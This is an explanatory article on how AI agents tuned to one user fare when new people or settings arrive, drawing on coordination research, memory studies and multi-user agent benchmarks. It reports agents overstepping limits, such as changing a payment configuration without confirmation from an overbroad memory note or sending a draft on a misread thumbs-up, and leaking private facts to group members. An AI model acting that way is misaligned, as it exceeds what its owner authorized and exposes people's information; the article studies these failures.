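# How AI agents tuned to one user behave with new people and in new settings

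## What tuning an agent to one user involves, and what can change around it

A personalized agent is an AI system that acts with tools, or on someone's behalf, and is tuned to a particular user or a narrow setting. Tuning means adapting the agent through written instructions, memory, or training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The owner is the person the agent serves. An agent that suits its owner well can still fail or become unpredictable when other people talk to it or when it moves to a new setting. How often this happens, and whether tuning causes it, are open questions.

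In a hypothetical case, a project manager has used the same assistant since the spring to draft her emails and rearrange her meetings. It has noted that she likes short answers, takes no calls before ten, lets it decline invitations without asking her, and is thinking of dropping a supplier. In October she adds the assistant to her team's group chat, where eight colleagues can write to it, and one of them asks it to set up a call with that supplier. This raises questions that nobody had to settle while she was the only person writing to it: whether the ten o'clock rule applies to a call she may not attend, whether the assistant can decline a colleague's invitation, and what it should answer if someone asks how things stand with the supplier.

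The manager is invented, but the software is real: OpenClaw is a personal agent that people reach through ordinary messaging apps. OpenClaw's *The main session* explains that all direct messages go into one rolling conversation by default. Group chats get separate sessions, and the main conversation receives short notices about them, though the owner can route a trusted team room straight into the main conversation. OpenClaw recommends the single shared conversation for an agent with one user and advises separating direct messages by sender once several people can write to it. The developers evidently think a second person changes something, but their advice is a design judgement and doesn't establish how large the problem is.

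*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary agent as a policy π(a | s, h), which selects an action a given the state s of its surroundings (messages, tool outputs) and its own internal state h. A personalized agent follows π(a | s, h, p_u), where p_u represents the preferences of user u. When a colleague writes to the manager's assistant, s changes immediately, but p_u stays the same until somebody updates it or switches it off. The paper scores the agent by R_u, the satisfaction of user u, and the formula has no term for a colleague's satisfaction.

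### Where the tuning sits

Distinguishing between instructions, memory and weights helps in working out what an agent keeps when it moves to a new user or setting. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) instead sorts methods into three levels, which are the model's input, its parameters and its training objective. That grouping is less useful for this purpose because an objective is a goal of the tuning, not a place where anything is stored.

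Instructions are text that the model reads before the conversation starts, often in the form of a user profile. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* recommends writing stable preferences as current commands, without dates or status. The manager's profile might therefore contain the line "Decline meetings before ten", with no mention of whose meetings. Any session that loads the profile loads all of it, whoever is typing, though the owner can read and change the line. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that prompts can steer a model's surface behaviour but can't easily reshape its underlying reasoning. If so, this kind of tuning is comparatively shallow.

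Memory holds past conversations, decisions, and notes the agent wrote for itself. Software commonly retrieves them by their similarity to the current request, so what it retrieves depends partly on what the new people ask. A colleague's question about the supplier can retrieve a note that months of calendar requests never did. Notes about permission need more care than most. OpenClaw advises recording the condition under which such a note applies, when it expires, and whose authority it rests on, and warns that a note does not enforce anything. Hard limits belong in approval settings and in sandboxing, which restricts what the program can reach.

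An agent's memory of a user does not have to follow that user into a new setting. In Claude Tag, a version of the AI model Claude that works inside a team's Slack channels, Anthropic keeps notes by channel and stores those from one-to-one messages separately. An assistant built this way would join the manager's team chat without the notes from her private conversation, and so without the tuning they provided.

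Weights are the hardest of the three to inspect. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the large model frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter. At each adapted layer, the adapter contributes an update D = sBA, where A and B are thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) describes giving each user a private adapter that applies the same update to all of that user's queries. One such adapter has 4.19 million parameters, while the paper's alternative fits only eight numbers per user on top of components that all users share. The manager can't find and delete a number that means "no calls before ten" in either case. An operator can detach a whole private adapter, but only if the system can tell that somebody else is now writing.

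The same difference applies to workplace agents. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service for fitting agents to an organization's documents and standards, offered adjustments to the context, the tools and the model itself in its early-access version. If someone whose data was used to train the model makes a valid deletion request, the organization has to retrain the model, whereas removing that person from a notes file only requires editing the file.

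These categories overlap in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaAgent*, build a separate system prompt for each user from that user's memory and keep revising it, so the memory becomes an instruction. Xu and colleagues count information stored in a model's parameters as one form of memory. Two experiments on "memory" may therefore have tested rather different things, and it helps to check what text or trained parameters were in place when the new person arrived. Access to accounts is separate from tuning. An agent that can open its owner's mailbox poses a risk in a group chat even if nobody has tuned it.

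### What can change around the agent

Social context means who is present, what roles and authority they hold, and what is appropriate to say to whom. It can change in several ways, which require quite different things of the agent.

The simplest change is that one user replaces another. Anthropic suggests that a Claude Tag user set up their own channel for ongoing work, where memory builds up and from which they can later hand a thread to a teammate. After the handoff, every message still comes from one person with the same authority as before, and the only mismatch is between the old user's habits and what the new user wants.

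When several people are present, the agent also has to keep track of who is speaking, whom a reply is for, and whose preferences count when they conflict. When OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT, it left personal memory out of them (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT treated the creator of a group "like a stranger". According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026.

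People's authority over an agent can change even when the number of people doesn't. A principal is a person whose instructions the agent is supposed to weigh, and an interlocutor is anyone who talks to it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of a translator, for whom the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. Among principals, the business that deploys the model ordinarily gets more trust than the members of the public who use it.

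In Claude Tag, who can direct Claude in a channel depends on the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* explains that anyone can redirect an ordinary channel session by replying in the thread. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* covers tasks that draw on one person's own calendar or email, where Claude is designed to take direction from that person and treat everyone else's messages as information. If a colleague types "add the vendor quotes", Claude should treat the message as an instruction in an ordinary session but as information in a task that uses someone else's email. An agent tuned on private conversations has never had to make this distinction.

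Finally, the task or the stakes can change while the user stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic extended Claude's chat memory to Cowork, its product for longer research and drafting work, as TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reported. Gârbacea points out that one person may want different answers when idly exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. An agent that learned from the manager's casual questions to keep answers brief could leave out a caveat she needs before signing a contract.

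Her team chat combines these changes. It adds eight people whose authority is uncertain, and it probably changes the work too. If the assistant does badly there, she cannot work out which change caused the problem by comparing its performance with how it did in private.

In machine learning, distribution shift is a mismatch between the cases a system was fitted to and the cases it later handles. This happens to the manager's assistant when her colleagues start writing to it.

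A shortcut is a rule that works on the training cases because of an accidental regularity and fails when that regularity is gone. For example, if every training message came from the owner, an agent that follows the latest message scores as well as one that follows the owner. The two agents behave differently only when someone else sends a message.

### What counts as collapse

A tuned agent collapses when, after the people or the setting change, its performance falls to or below that of the same agent without the tuning. The comparison is with the untuned agent because almost any assistant may do worse in a nine-way conversation than in a private one. A tuned agent that gets worse in the group but still outperforms the untuned one has not collapsed. If its lead has narrowed, the tuning helps less than before, but it still helps, so the smaller lead is not a reason to remove it.

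Overreach is learned behaviour that continues, often competently, where it is no longer appropriate. Suppose the assistant declines a nine o'clock invitation on a colleague's behalf because the manager takes no calls before ten. The reply is polite and offers a sensible alternative, but the assistant has applied the manager's preference to the wrong person. This error may be harder to notice than a garbled reply because the assistant still writes competently.

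Disclosing information to the wrong people is a separate failure. The assistant could arrange the supplier call perfectly but tell the supplier that the manager may drop them. A grader who checks only whether the call took place would give the assistant full marks. An evaluation therefore needs to count overreach and disclosure separately, in addition to scoring finished tasks.

### Separating the tuning from the setting

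To find out what the tuning contributed, an experimenter needs four scores: the tuned and the untuned agent, each in the old setting and in the new one. The measure is

(tuned in new − tuned in old) − (untuned in new − untuned in old).

Economists call this a difference in differences. A negative result means the tuned agent lost more, or gained less, from the move than the untuned agent.

Suppose someone gives each version of the manager's assistant 100 scheduling tasks in private and 100 comparable ones in the team chat, then counts the successes. The numbers are invented.

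| | Alone with the owner | In the team chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned agent | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| Untuned agent | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Difference in differences | | | 0 |

Both agents succeed at 30 fewer tasks in the team chat because it is a harder setting. The first row shows only the tuned agent's drop from 90 successes to 60, so someone who read it alone might blame the months of personalization. Tuning adds ten successes in either setting, and removing it would make the agent do worse.

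If the tuned agent scores 55 in the team chat, the measure is −5. The agent has lost half of its original ten-point lead, so this is a smaller benefit. If it scores 45, the measure is −15 and the tuned agent has collapsed, because it now scores below the untuned one. The dividing line in this example is −10, where the move has erased the whole original lead. Telling whether a negative measure indicates collapse therefore requires knowing how large the original lead was.

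The subtraction rests on the assumption that, without any special effect of the tuning, both agents would have lost the same number of points. This can't hold near the ends of a scale, since an agent that starts with 20 successes can't lose 30. The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in points or as proportions. In the table, the tuned agent lost a third of its successes and the untuned agent lost three eighths, so the tuned agent held up slightly better proportionally. The grader also has to apply the same standard in both settings. If success means "the owner is pleased" in private and "the group is pleased" in the chat, part of the measured change comes from the different standards.

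Few studies test both a tuned and an untuned agent in both the original and the new conditions. If a study doesn't test an untuned agent in the new setting, a drop in the tuned agent's performance may only mean that the task is harder. An experiment with only one audience can show that tuning altered behaviour, but it cannot attribute the difference to a change of people. The same reasoning applies whether the messages come from humans or from user simulators, which are models playing the part of users.

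Averages can also hide unpredictability. An agent that completes 60 tasks on every run may have the same mean as one that swings between 30 and 90, but the manager would have good reason to trust the second one less. Repeated runs show how much each agent's scores vary, and the same subtraction works on that spread. A positive result means that the move increased the spread more for the tuned agent than for the untuned one.

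## Four views of what happens when a tuned agent meets new people

Researchers disagree about what such comparisons would show. Some expect a tuned agent to break down with strangers, while others think a capable model will cope. A third view is that the agent will keep working well but apply its owner's rules in the wrong places. A fourth is that tuning doesn't matter much, because models struggle with several people at once no matter who tuned them. Much of the argument comes from cooperative games, so applying it to the manager's assistant takes some extrapolation.

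### Habits learned from one partner

Self-play trains a program by having it play every side of a game. It has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where each side only has to beat the other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains why self-play can go wrong when the players have to cooperate.

In their example, two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program that trains with itself settles on one of the nine, say the fourth, and scores a full point every time. Another program, trained separately, settles on the seventh. When these two programs play together, they score nothing. Programs trained this way would score about 0.11 points on average at a first meeting, since they would match one time in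 nine. Two strangers who thought it through would both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play never settles on that lever, because it is worth less with the training partner.

Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), the joint score of the two players' strategies. Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ randomly relabels choices that are interchangeable under the rules. Under other-play, always pulling the fourth lever scores very little in training, so the program learns to pull the lever worth 0.9.

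Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, make a similar argument about assistants. They treat the user as the assistant's environment, since what a user writes next depends on the assistant's last reply. User simulators are often cooperative and predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained only with predictable simulators may learn to please them. Its errors can then compound with people, as each poor reply moves the conversation further from those it was trained on.

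Suh and colleagues varied both the training partner and the later users. The assistant trained with a role-playing model lost its advantage with real people and did about as well as the untrained one, a borderline case of collapse.

The manager and her assistant could easily develop a habit of this kind. Suppose that since the spring she has put a thumbs-up on a draft when she wants it sent. A thumbs-up doesn't have to mean "send", but that is how the two of them use it. When a colleague gives a draft a thumbs-up to show he has read it, the assistant sends the draft to the supplier. Testing with the manager alone would not have revealed the problem.

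### Ability that carries across people

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, agree that self-play produces arbitrary conventions, but they think general-purpose language models can now avoid them. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without prior arrangement. Their coding agents are language models with ordinary software for editing files and running code. Each agent reads the rules of a game, writes a program to play it, and revises the program after testing it with copies of itself. This is how self-play works too, but the agent is told to write a program that will do well with a stranger. Programs from separate runs, and from different companies' models, cooperate well.

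One possible reason is that language models start with a lot in common. Hu and colleagues mention the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. People solve it using context they already share, which Hu and colleagues excluded from their problem by assumption. Chirra and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining, the general training on text before any tuning, may play a similar role.

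A capable agent can also avoid committing to a convention too early. Some of the programs signal which convention they intend to use, then switch to another if the partner departs from it. If a group already has conventions, someone can write them down for the agent. For example, the manager could write that a thumbs-up in the team chat only means "I've read this".

Weaker models did worse at the same games, so on this view the problem should shrink as models improve. But when Chirra and colleagues asked for the best possible score in self-play, the stronger models produced more specialised programs, which lost more when paired with strangers. A stronger model seems able to do well either in self-play or with strangers, depending on what someone asks it for. Chirra and colleagues also warn against reading their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.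 They varied the model, its objective and its partner, but none of the agents had an owner, and both players always had the same goal.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, are more pessimistic, although the two teams share members. In one of their games, a player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell a partner which it is. "On means cat" works as well as "on means dog". The player can instead pay to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, which is the sensible choice with a stranger. Many of the models signalled anyway, and called their own code the "natural" one. One recognised that any code was arbitrary but still picked one. Alphabetical order doesn't reliably settle the choice, because players may read the rules in different languages: "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before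 *Katze* (cat) in German. Shared words can help strangers coordinate, but they also create new ways to mismatch.

Chirra and colleagues reply that these experiments mostly used older models, which wrote their programs in a single pass without trying them out. The point about older models is only partly convincing, because Hayler and colleagues also tested some newer models and found no steady improvement. The point about untested programs seems stronger, but it is less encouraging for the manager, because her assistant has to answer a colleague without rehearsing the conversation first.

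### Competence in the wrong place

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that overreaches instead of breaking down. Its main example is the notes an agent writes for itself.

A user who is clearing out old files tells the agent to go ahead without checking. The agent writes down that this user doesn't want to confirm actions, and in a later session it changes a payment configuration without asking. Liang and colleagues write the full memory as (act, c₀), meaning "act directly in circumstance c₀". The agent recorded only (act, ·), which leaves out the circumstance. If acting directly is harmful in every other circumstance, an agent that follows this note exactly will do harm at a rate of P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later situations x that differ from the original one. For example, if one in five later requests comes from outside c₀, the agent will get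 one in five wrong.

Better notes would not fully solve this, because an agent can also read too much into an accurate record, even a complete transcript of the original conversation. A filter for malicious content would not catch the problem either, because there is no attacker and every interaction was harmless.

Liang and colleagues doubt that greater ability reliably prevents the fault, since the capacity that lets an agent learn from each interaction also lets it apply the lesson too broadly. They compared agents with and without memory on tasks outside the memory's scope. In one test, newer models misbehaved more than older ones when both had notes, although the strongest model barely changed. The comparisons did not introduce a new person, and the researchers leave memory shared by several users for later work. Their argument extends to the team chat if "a colleague is asking" is treated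 as one more circumstance that the note omits. That seems reasonable for a note such as the manager's permission to decline invitations.

### Models built for one person at a time

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the problem to how developers build language models. Chat formats typically have one slot for the user, so when eight colleagues write, the software has to put all their messages into that slot, with names attached as ordinary text. Training also centers on a single user. The model learns to give one good reply to one conversation, and preference training commonly scores that reply with a single number representing what some average user would like. That number can't show that a reply suits the finance director but harms an engineer.

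An agent with one principal only has to choose the action a that gives the highest utility u(a). With N principals, Yang and colleagues have it maximise

Σ wᵢUᵢ(a),

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ is that person's priority, subject to rules about whose instructions prevail and who may see what. Somebody has to supply the weights and the rules. They call the change a "qualitative shift", and on their account an assistant straight out of the box would face it too. Personalization may add to the difficulty, but removing it wouldn't give the model a way to weigh eight people's wishes.

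*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that private facts are harder to protect in a group. If the manager's assistant knows five private facts about her and is talking to one colleague, it has to judge whether that colleague should know each of the five. In a chat with eight colleagues it has forty such judgments to make, and sharing a fact is a leak if even one colleague shouldn't know it. Stronger models keep better track of who is present, but they still leak, sometimes after correctly answering a direct question about who should know what. The study varied the audience but gave every agent the private memories, so it can't isolate the effect of tuning from the effect of the group.

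Yang and colleagues' own controls also limit their case, because they show that more people don't always make things worse. Their models arranged meetings more successfully when one organiser spoke for everybody, with the same calendars to reconcile. But the effect on confidentiality was mixed, and some models protected information better when legitimate colleagues were present than when they faced an attacker alone.

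### The same team chat under each view

None of these researchers discusses the manager's assistant, but their arguments suggest different results for it. Suppose she first hands it to one colleague and later adds it to the team chat, with an untuned copy doing the same work for comparison.

| If the main story is... | One colleague takes over | The whole team writes | She switches to a stronger model |
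|---|---|---|---|
| Habits from one partner | The tuned agent misreads him; the untuned copy doesn't | More strangers, more misreadings | The habits remain and may be more specialised |
| General ability | It adjusts quickly | It adjusts, given a clear account of who is there | Most of the trouble goes away |
| Overreach | It works well, but by the manager's rules | The same, for eight people | No reliable improvement |
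| Too many people at once | Both copies cope | Both copies get worse by similar amounts | It tracks people better, but still mishandles some conflicts and secrets |

If habits cause the problem, the difference in differences should be clearly negative, even with one new user. If the number of people causes it, the difference in differences should be near zero in the team chat, with a large drop for both copies. If ability is the explanation, it should also be near zero, but the drops should be small. Overreach might not show up in the count of finished tasks.

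Several of these views could be true of the same assistant. It could misread a thumbs-up and also decline someone else's invitation. Overreach and group size can also make each other worse. The clearest example is secrets, which an assistant can reveal only if it keeps private notes about the manager and talks to people other than her. Even the optimism of Chirra and colleagues is partly compatible with the pessimism of Yang and colleagues, because working with one stranger who wants the same result is a different skill from choosing between two colleagues who want different results.

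### Where the views part

One disagreement is about how much strangers share. Hu and colleagues assume that they share only the rules of the game, while Chirra and colleagues think language models may share much more. The answer for a personalized agent is probably mixed. The manager's colleagues share a language and an office with her, but not the private understandings she has built up with her assistant, which are what the tuning added. A capable agent might realise this and ask what a thumbs-up means, though the cat-and-dog game gives some reason to doubt that it would.

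The dispute over ability is sharper, though the two sides partly measure different things. Chirra and colleagues measure whether an agent can work with a new partner, while Liang and colleagues measure whether it holds back when an old lesson no longer applies. An agent could understand a new colleague perfectly and still act on an outdated lesson, so improvement on the first measure doesn't guarantee improvement on the second.

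It is still harder to tell from these arguments whether the tuning or the number of people does more harm. Liang and colleagues vary the memory but keep the same user, while Yang and colleagues vary the people around unpersonalized models, so both can be right about the factor they vary. Settling the question requires testing a tuned and an untuned agent, each with one newcomer and with several.

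The views also differ on how well the manager's months of satisfactory use test the assistant. Chirra and colleagues' results suggest that practice without strangers can be enough when the goal is to work with strangers, but her assistant was tuned only to suit her. Hu and colleagues would want it tested with partners it didn't train with. Liang and colleagues call for tests on tasks outside what the agent remembers, since it may still do well on familiar ones. Yang and colleagues found that models that protected confidential information in the first exchange often gave some of it away later, so even a successful first day in a team chat would not be enough.

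## Whether agents trained with one game partner can play with another

In a cooperative game, researchers can replace an agent's partner without changing the rules, goal or scoring. This makes these games a good way to test whether an agent picks up habits from one partner that fail with another. They can't show how an agent handles divided authority or private information.

### Why two good players can be bad partners

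A self-play score measures how an agent does with the partner it trained with. A cross-play score measures how it does with a partner from a separate training run. For a game with two roles, Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of agents i and j as

J(i, j) = ½ E[J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)],

where πᵢ¹ is agent i's strategy in the first role, πⱼ² is agent j's strategy in the second, J is the score that two strategies earn together, and E takes the average over training runs. The agents play both ways round because one of them might give signals well but read them badly. Subtracting the cross-play score from the self-play score gives the cost of changing partners.

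That loss can be large when a game has several equally good conventions. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to complete five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. "Red" would have worked just as well, so an agent from another training run may have learned that instead. As with the levers, two runs match only by chance. Longer training doesn't fix this, because each agent already gets full marks with its own partner.

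### What a private code is worth

The payoffs in Cat and Dog, the game with the light and the wall, let us compare a private code with a safe alternative. Alice, who sees the animal, can signal with the light for free, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for 1 point. If her partner, Bob, guesses correctly, the pair earns 10 points, and if he guesses wrong, it loses 10. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair is certain to get 10 − 5 = 5 points.

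Suppose instead that Alice signals, and that p is the probability that Bob reads the light as she meant it. If he guesses, the pair can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points. This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either code have a p of 0.5, so signalling is worth nothing on average, which is worse than ending the game at once. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns the pair half a point, and he should do so unless p is above 0.525.

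In self-play, p is 1 because both players learned the same code. Signalling then earns 10 points and removing the wall earns 5, so training will always favour the signal. But with a stranger who guesses, signalling earns 5 points less than removing the wall.

Suppose an agent can't tell who its partner is and meets its training partner in a share q of its games. Signalling earns 10q points on average, so the private code is the better policy when q is above one half. An agent that can tell its partners apart does better still, because it can signal to its old partner and remove the wall for everyone else. The manager's assistant is in a similar position if most of its messages still come from her. Forgetting her shorthand would make it worse at most of its work, so it would do better to keep the shorthand and check who is writing.

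### How language models play Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues tested language models as text agents, which read the rules and chose moves one at a time, and as code agents, which wrote a complete program for both roles in advance. The code agents used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The nine games included Cat and Dog, two ten-round versions of it, a small version of Hanabi, and puzzles in which two players must cross a fragile bridge or pass in a narrow tunnel. The instructions explained cross-play and asked for high scores in it, so nobody had tuned these agents to a particular partner.

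The programs still relied on private codes. In Cat and Dog, they averaged 9.75 points when each played both roles, 2.41 with another program from the same model, and −0.51 with a program from a different model. GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with one another and −3.03 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs did poorly even with one another, averaging −7.5, but that figure comes from only three pairs.

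In one failed game between text agents, for example, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that an action goes with the first option, so it turned the light on to signal a cat. It had considered taking a certain 5 points but preferred the chance of 10. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a warning and guessed dog, without considering that it could decline to guess.

Hayler and colleagues tested whether a model can coordinate with itself by telling the text agents that they were playing with an identical copy. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, compared with about 75% without it. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

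More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Neither a newer model nor more reasoning guarantees that an agent will make the safe choice with a stranger.

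Hayler and colleagues got better results with a short written principle, a definition of good coordination that told agents to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. In a test with four models, every pairing given this text scored exactly 5. But the same text hurt performance in a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to work out a code together. GPT-5.2's average fell from about 83 to 50, the score a pair gets by giving up points to reveal the answer every time. An assistant with a similar rule would keep asking colleagues what a thumbs-up means even after they had explained it.

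### Unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions

A low cross-play score doesn't prove that two agents have different conventions. Many earlier studies of coordination used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents by self-play on each of the five original Overcooked layouts. On two layouts, the agents played about as well with agents they hadn't trained with as with their own partners. In Cramped Room, they scored 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play. On the other three layouts, they did much worse in cross-play. In Counter Circuit, their average score was 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play.

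The researchers suspected that the losses occurred because new partners put the agent in situations it had never seen, for example by walking round the kitchen the other way or leaving plates in odd places. To test this, they let the agents play together, saved every tenth situation, and used these as starting points for more self-play. No agent trained with another agent's strategy, so the agents couldn't learn a shared convention. Even so, cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, close to the self-play score of 200.

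The two causes have different remedies. If the manager's assistant does badly because it has never handled a nine-person thread, practice on such threads may be enough. If it misreads her colleagues' thumbs-up, it needs to learn what they mean by it, which more practice with her won't teach it.

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which the cooks do need a shared understanding. Only one of them can see which dish to make, a correct dish earns 20 points, and a wrong one costs 20. There are three kinds of kitchen, each with two layouts:

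- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe for a small cost, much like removing the wall in Cat and Dog.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct and can build a code from that.
- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can only show the recipe by putting ingredients in the pot.

Self-play agents did very badly with unfamiliar partners on these layouts. Their average score fell from 172 to 36 in Demo Cook Simple and from 145 to −81 in Test-Time Simple. Two cooks who never moved would score 0, and the agents did worse than that on four of the six layouts. Their scores also became harder to predict, with the standard deviation in Test-Time Simple rising from 22 in self-play to 99 in cross-play. Many agents had learned to signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner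 who didn't know the signal, they stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong dish.

Training from varied starting points raised the cross-play score to 112 in Demo Cook Simple, but in Test-Time Simple the score was still −55. Clashing conventions are therefore a real problem in these kitchens, but cross-play may exaggerate how serious the problem would be with people, because both agents have private conventions and neither can ask a question in words. The manager's colleague can write "Why did you send that?" and explain what he meant.

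### Training that prepares an agent for strangers

Other-play is meant to make arbitrary codes useless during training. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works in Hanabi. One of the two players sees the colours in a new random order in each game. Alice's "blue" may reach Bob as "red" in one game and "green" in the next, so the players can't give a colour's name a secret meaning. The numbers aren't shuffled, because their order is part of the rules, so agents trained this way tend to use a hint about a card's number to tell the partner that the card is safe to play. In preliminary tests with people, Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents scored higher than the best self-play agents.

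Other-play only works if a designer knows in advance which labels are interchangeable. Even in Hanabi, where this is clear, the original version scored about eight points less in cross-play than in self-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, suspect that the gap reflects a fundamental problem with the method, not just imperfect training. Swapping labels rules out conventions that depend on a label, but it may leave two different conventions available, and other-play has no way to choose between them.

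In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues applied other-play by swapping the ingredients. The agents averaged −3 with strangers in Test-Time Simple, which is much better than −81 but no better than standing still. Other-play also lowered scores with familiar partners, from 145 for ordinary self-play agents to 121.

Population training is a more direct approach, in which the agent trains with many partners. In one version, fictitious co-play, an agent learns to respond well to a group of self-play agents and to earlier, less skilled copies of them. It can't rely on one partner's habits because the next partner has different ones. In Demo Cook Simple, these agents scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. The gap is only 21 points, compared with 136 for ordinary self-play, but these agents did worse with all partners, including strangers. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the scores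 are also good. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and think a larger one might do better.

Agents can also be trained to learn about a partner as they play. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) created simulated partners with hidden preferences and trained an ideal teammate for each one. They trained a model to predict what the ideal teammate would do, given a record of recent games. With a new partner, the record starts empty and fills up as they play, while the model's weights stay the same. The system outperformed population training in Overcooked and in a football simulation. It also coped with sudden changes of partner, perhaps partly because new games push old ones out of the record, so the model stops using habits suited to the previous partner.

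However, recognising what a new partner is doing may not be enough to coordinate with them. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that language-model agents in Overcooked sometimes identify a partner's task correctly but continue with a plan that no longer fits it. Their own agent interrupts its plan when the partner's actions contradict its expectations.

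### Coding agents that expected strangers

The coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested did far better in OvercookedV2 than any of the earlier methods. Each agent had up to two hours to refine its program. The table gives the average self-play score followed by the average cross-play score with separately written programs from the same model.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
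|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 → 36 | 207 → 174 | 198 → 197 | 198 → 191 | 200 → 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 → 40 | 185 → 162 | 202 → 193 | 213 → 211 | 212 → 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 → −55 | 149 → 129 | 139 → 130 | 138 → 137 | 134 → 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 → −12 | 152 → 133 | 147 → 130 | 152 → 150 | 158 → 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 → −81 | 180 → 155 | 172 → 168 | 161 → 155 | 174 → 172 |
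| Test-Time Wide | 194 → −30 | 214 → 202 | 209 → 120 | 214 → 177 | 231 → 218 |

The three Claude and GPT-6 models kept nearly all of their score on most layouts. The clearest exception was Test-Time Wide, where Claude Opus 5 lost 89 points and GPT-6 Astra lost 37. On Grounded Coordination Ring, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 28 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 17. GPT-5.6 Sol lost between 12 and 33 points on every layout.

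The models could have read about these kitchens before the test. In a separate quiz, both Claude models named all six layouts. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, but its programs still beat every earlier method. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In one, Block Grid, ordinary self-play agents, which had specialised in one partner, scored 90 with their own partners and 31 with strangers, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 66.

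Results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative memory game in which players look at hidden cards and rearrange them. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, whereas other-play agents scored 6.6 and 4.8. The gap was larger for some models in harder versions. With sixteen cards, Claude Opus 5 scored 6.1 in self-play and 4.2 in cross-play.

None of this shows that a capable agent can shed habits learned from one partner, because these agents had not been tuned to a single partner. Their instructions also included a warning against private conventions that work only between copies, and the manager's assistant has never had such a warning.

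In a more informative experiment, Chirra and colleagues asked the same models only for the highest self-play score. This experiment comes close to the four-score comparison because it tests two kinds of program with familiar and unfamiliar partners. For the strongest models, the difference in differences is negative.

That experiment has two weaknesses. First, it changed the rule for choosing the final program along with the aim. The self-play condition kept the highest-scoring program, while in the other condition the model chose. Second, the gap can widen because a program does better with copies of itself, even if it does no worse with strangers. The wider gap supports the idea that tuning to one partner makes an agent more sensitive to a change of partner, but it doesn't establish that performance with strangers collapses.

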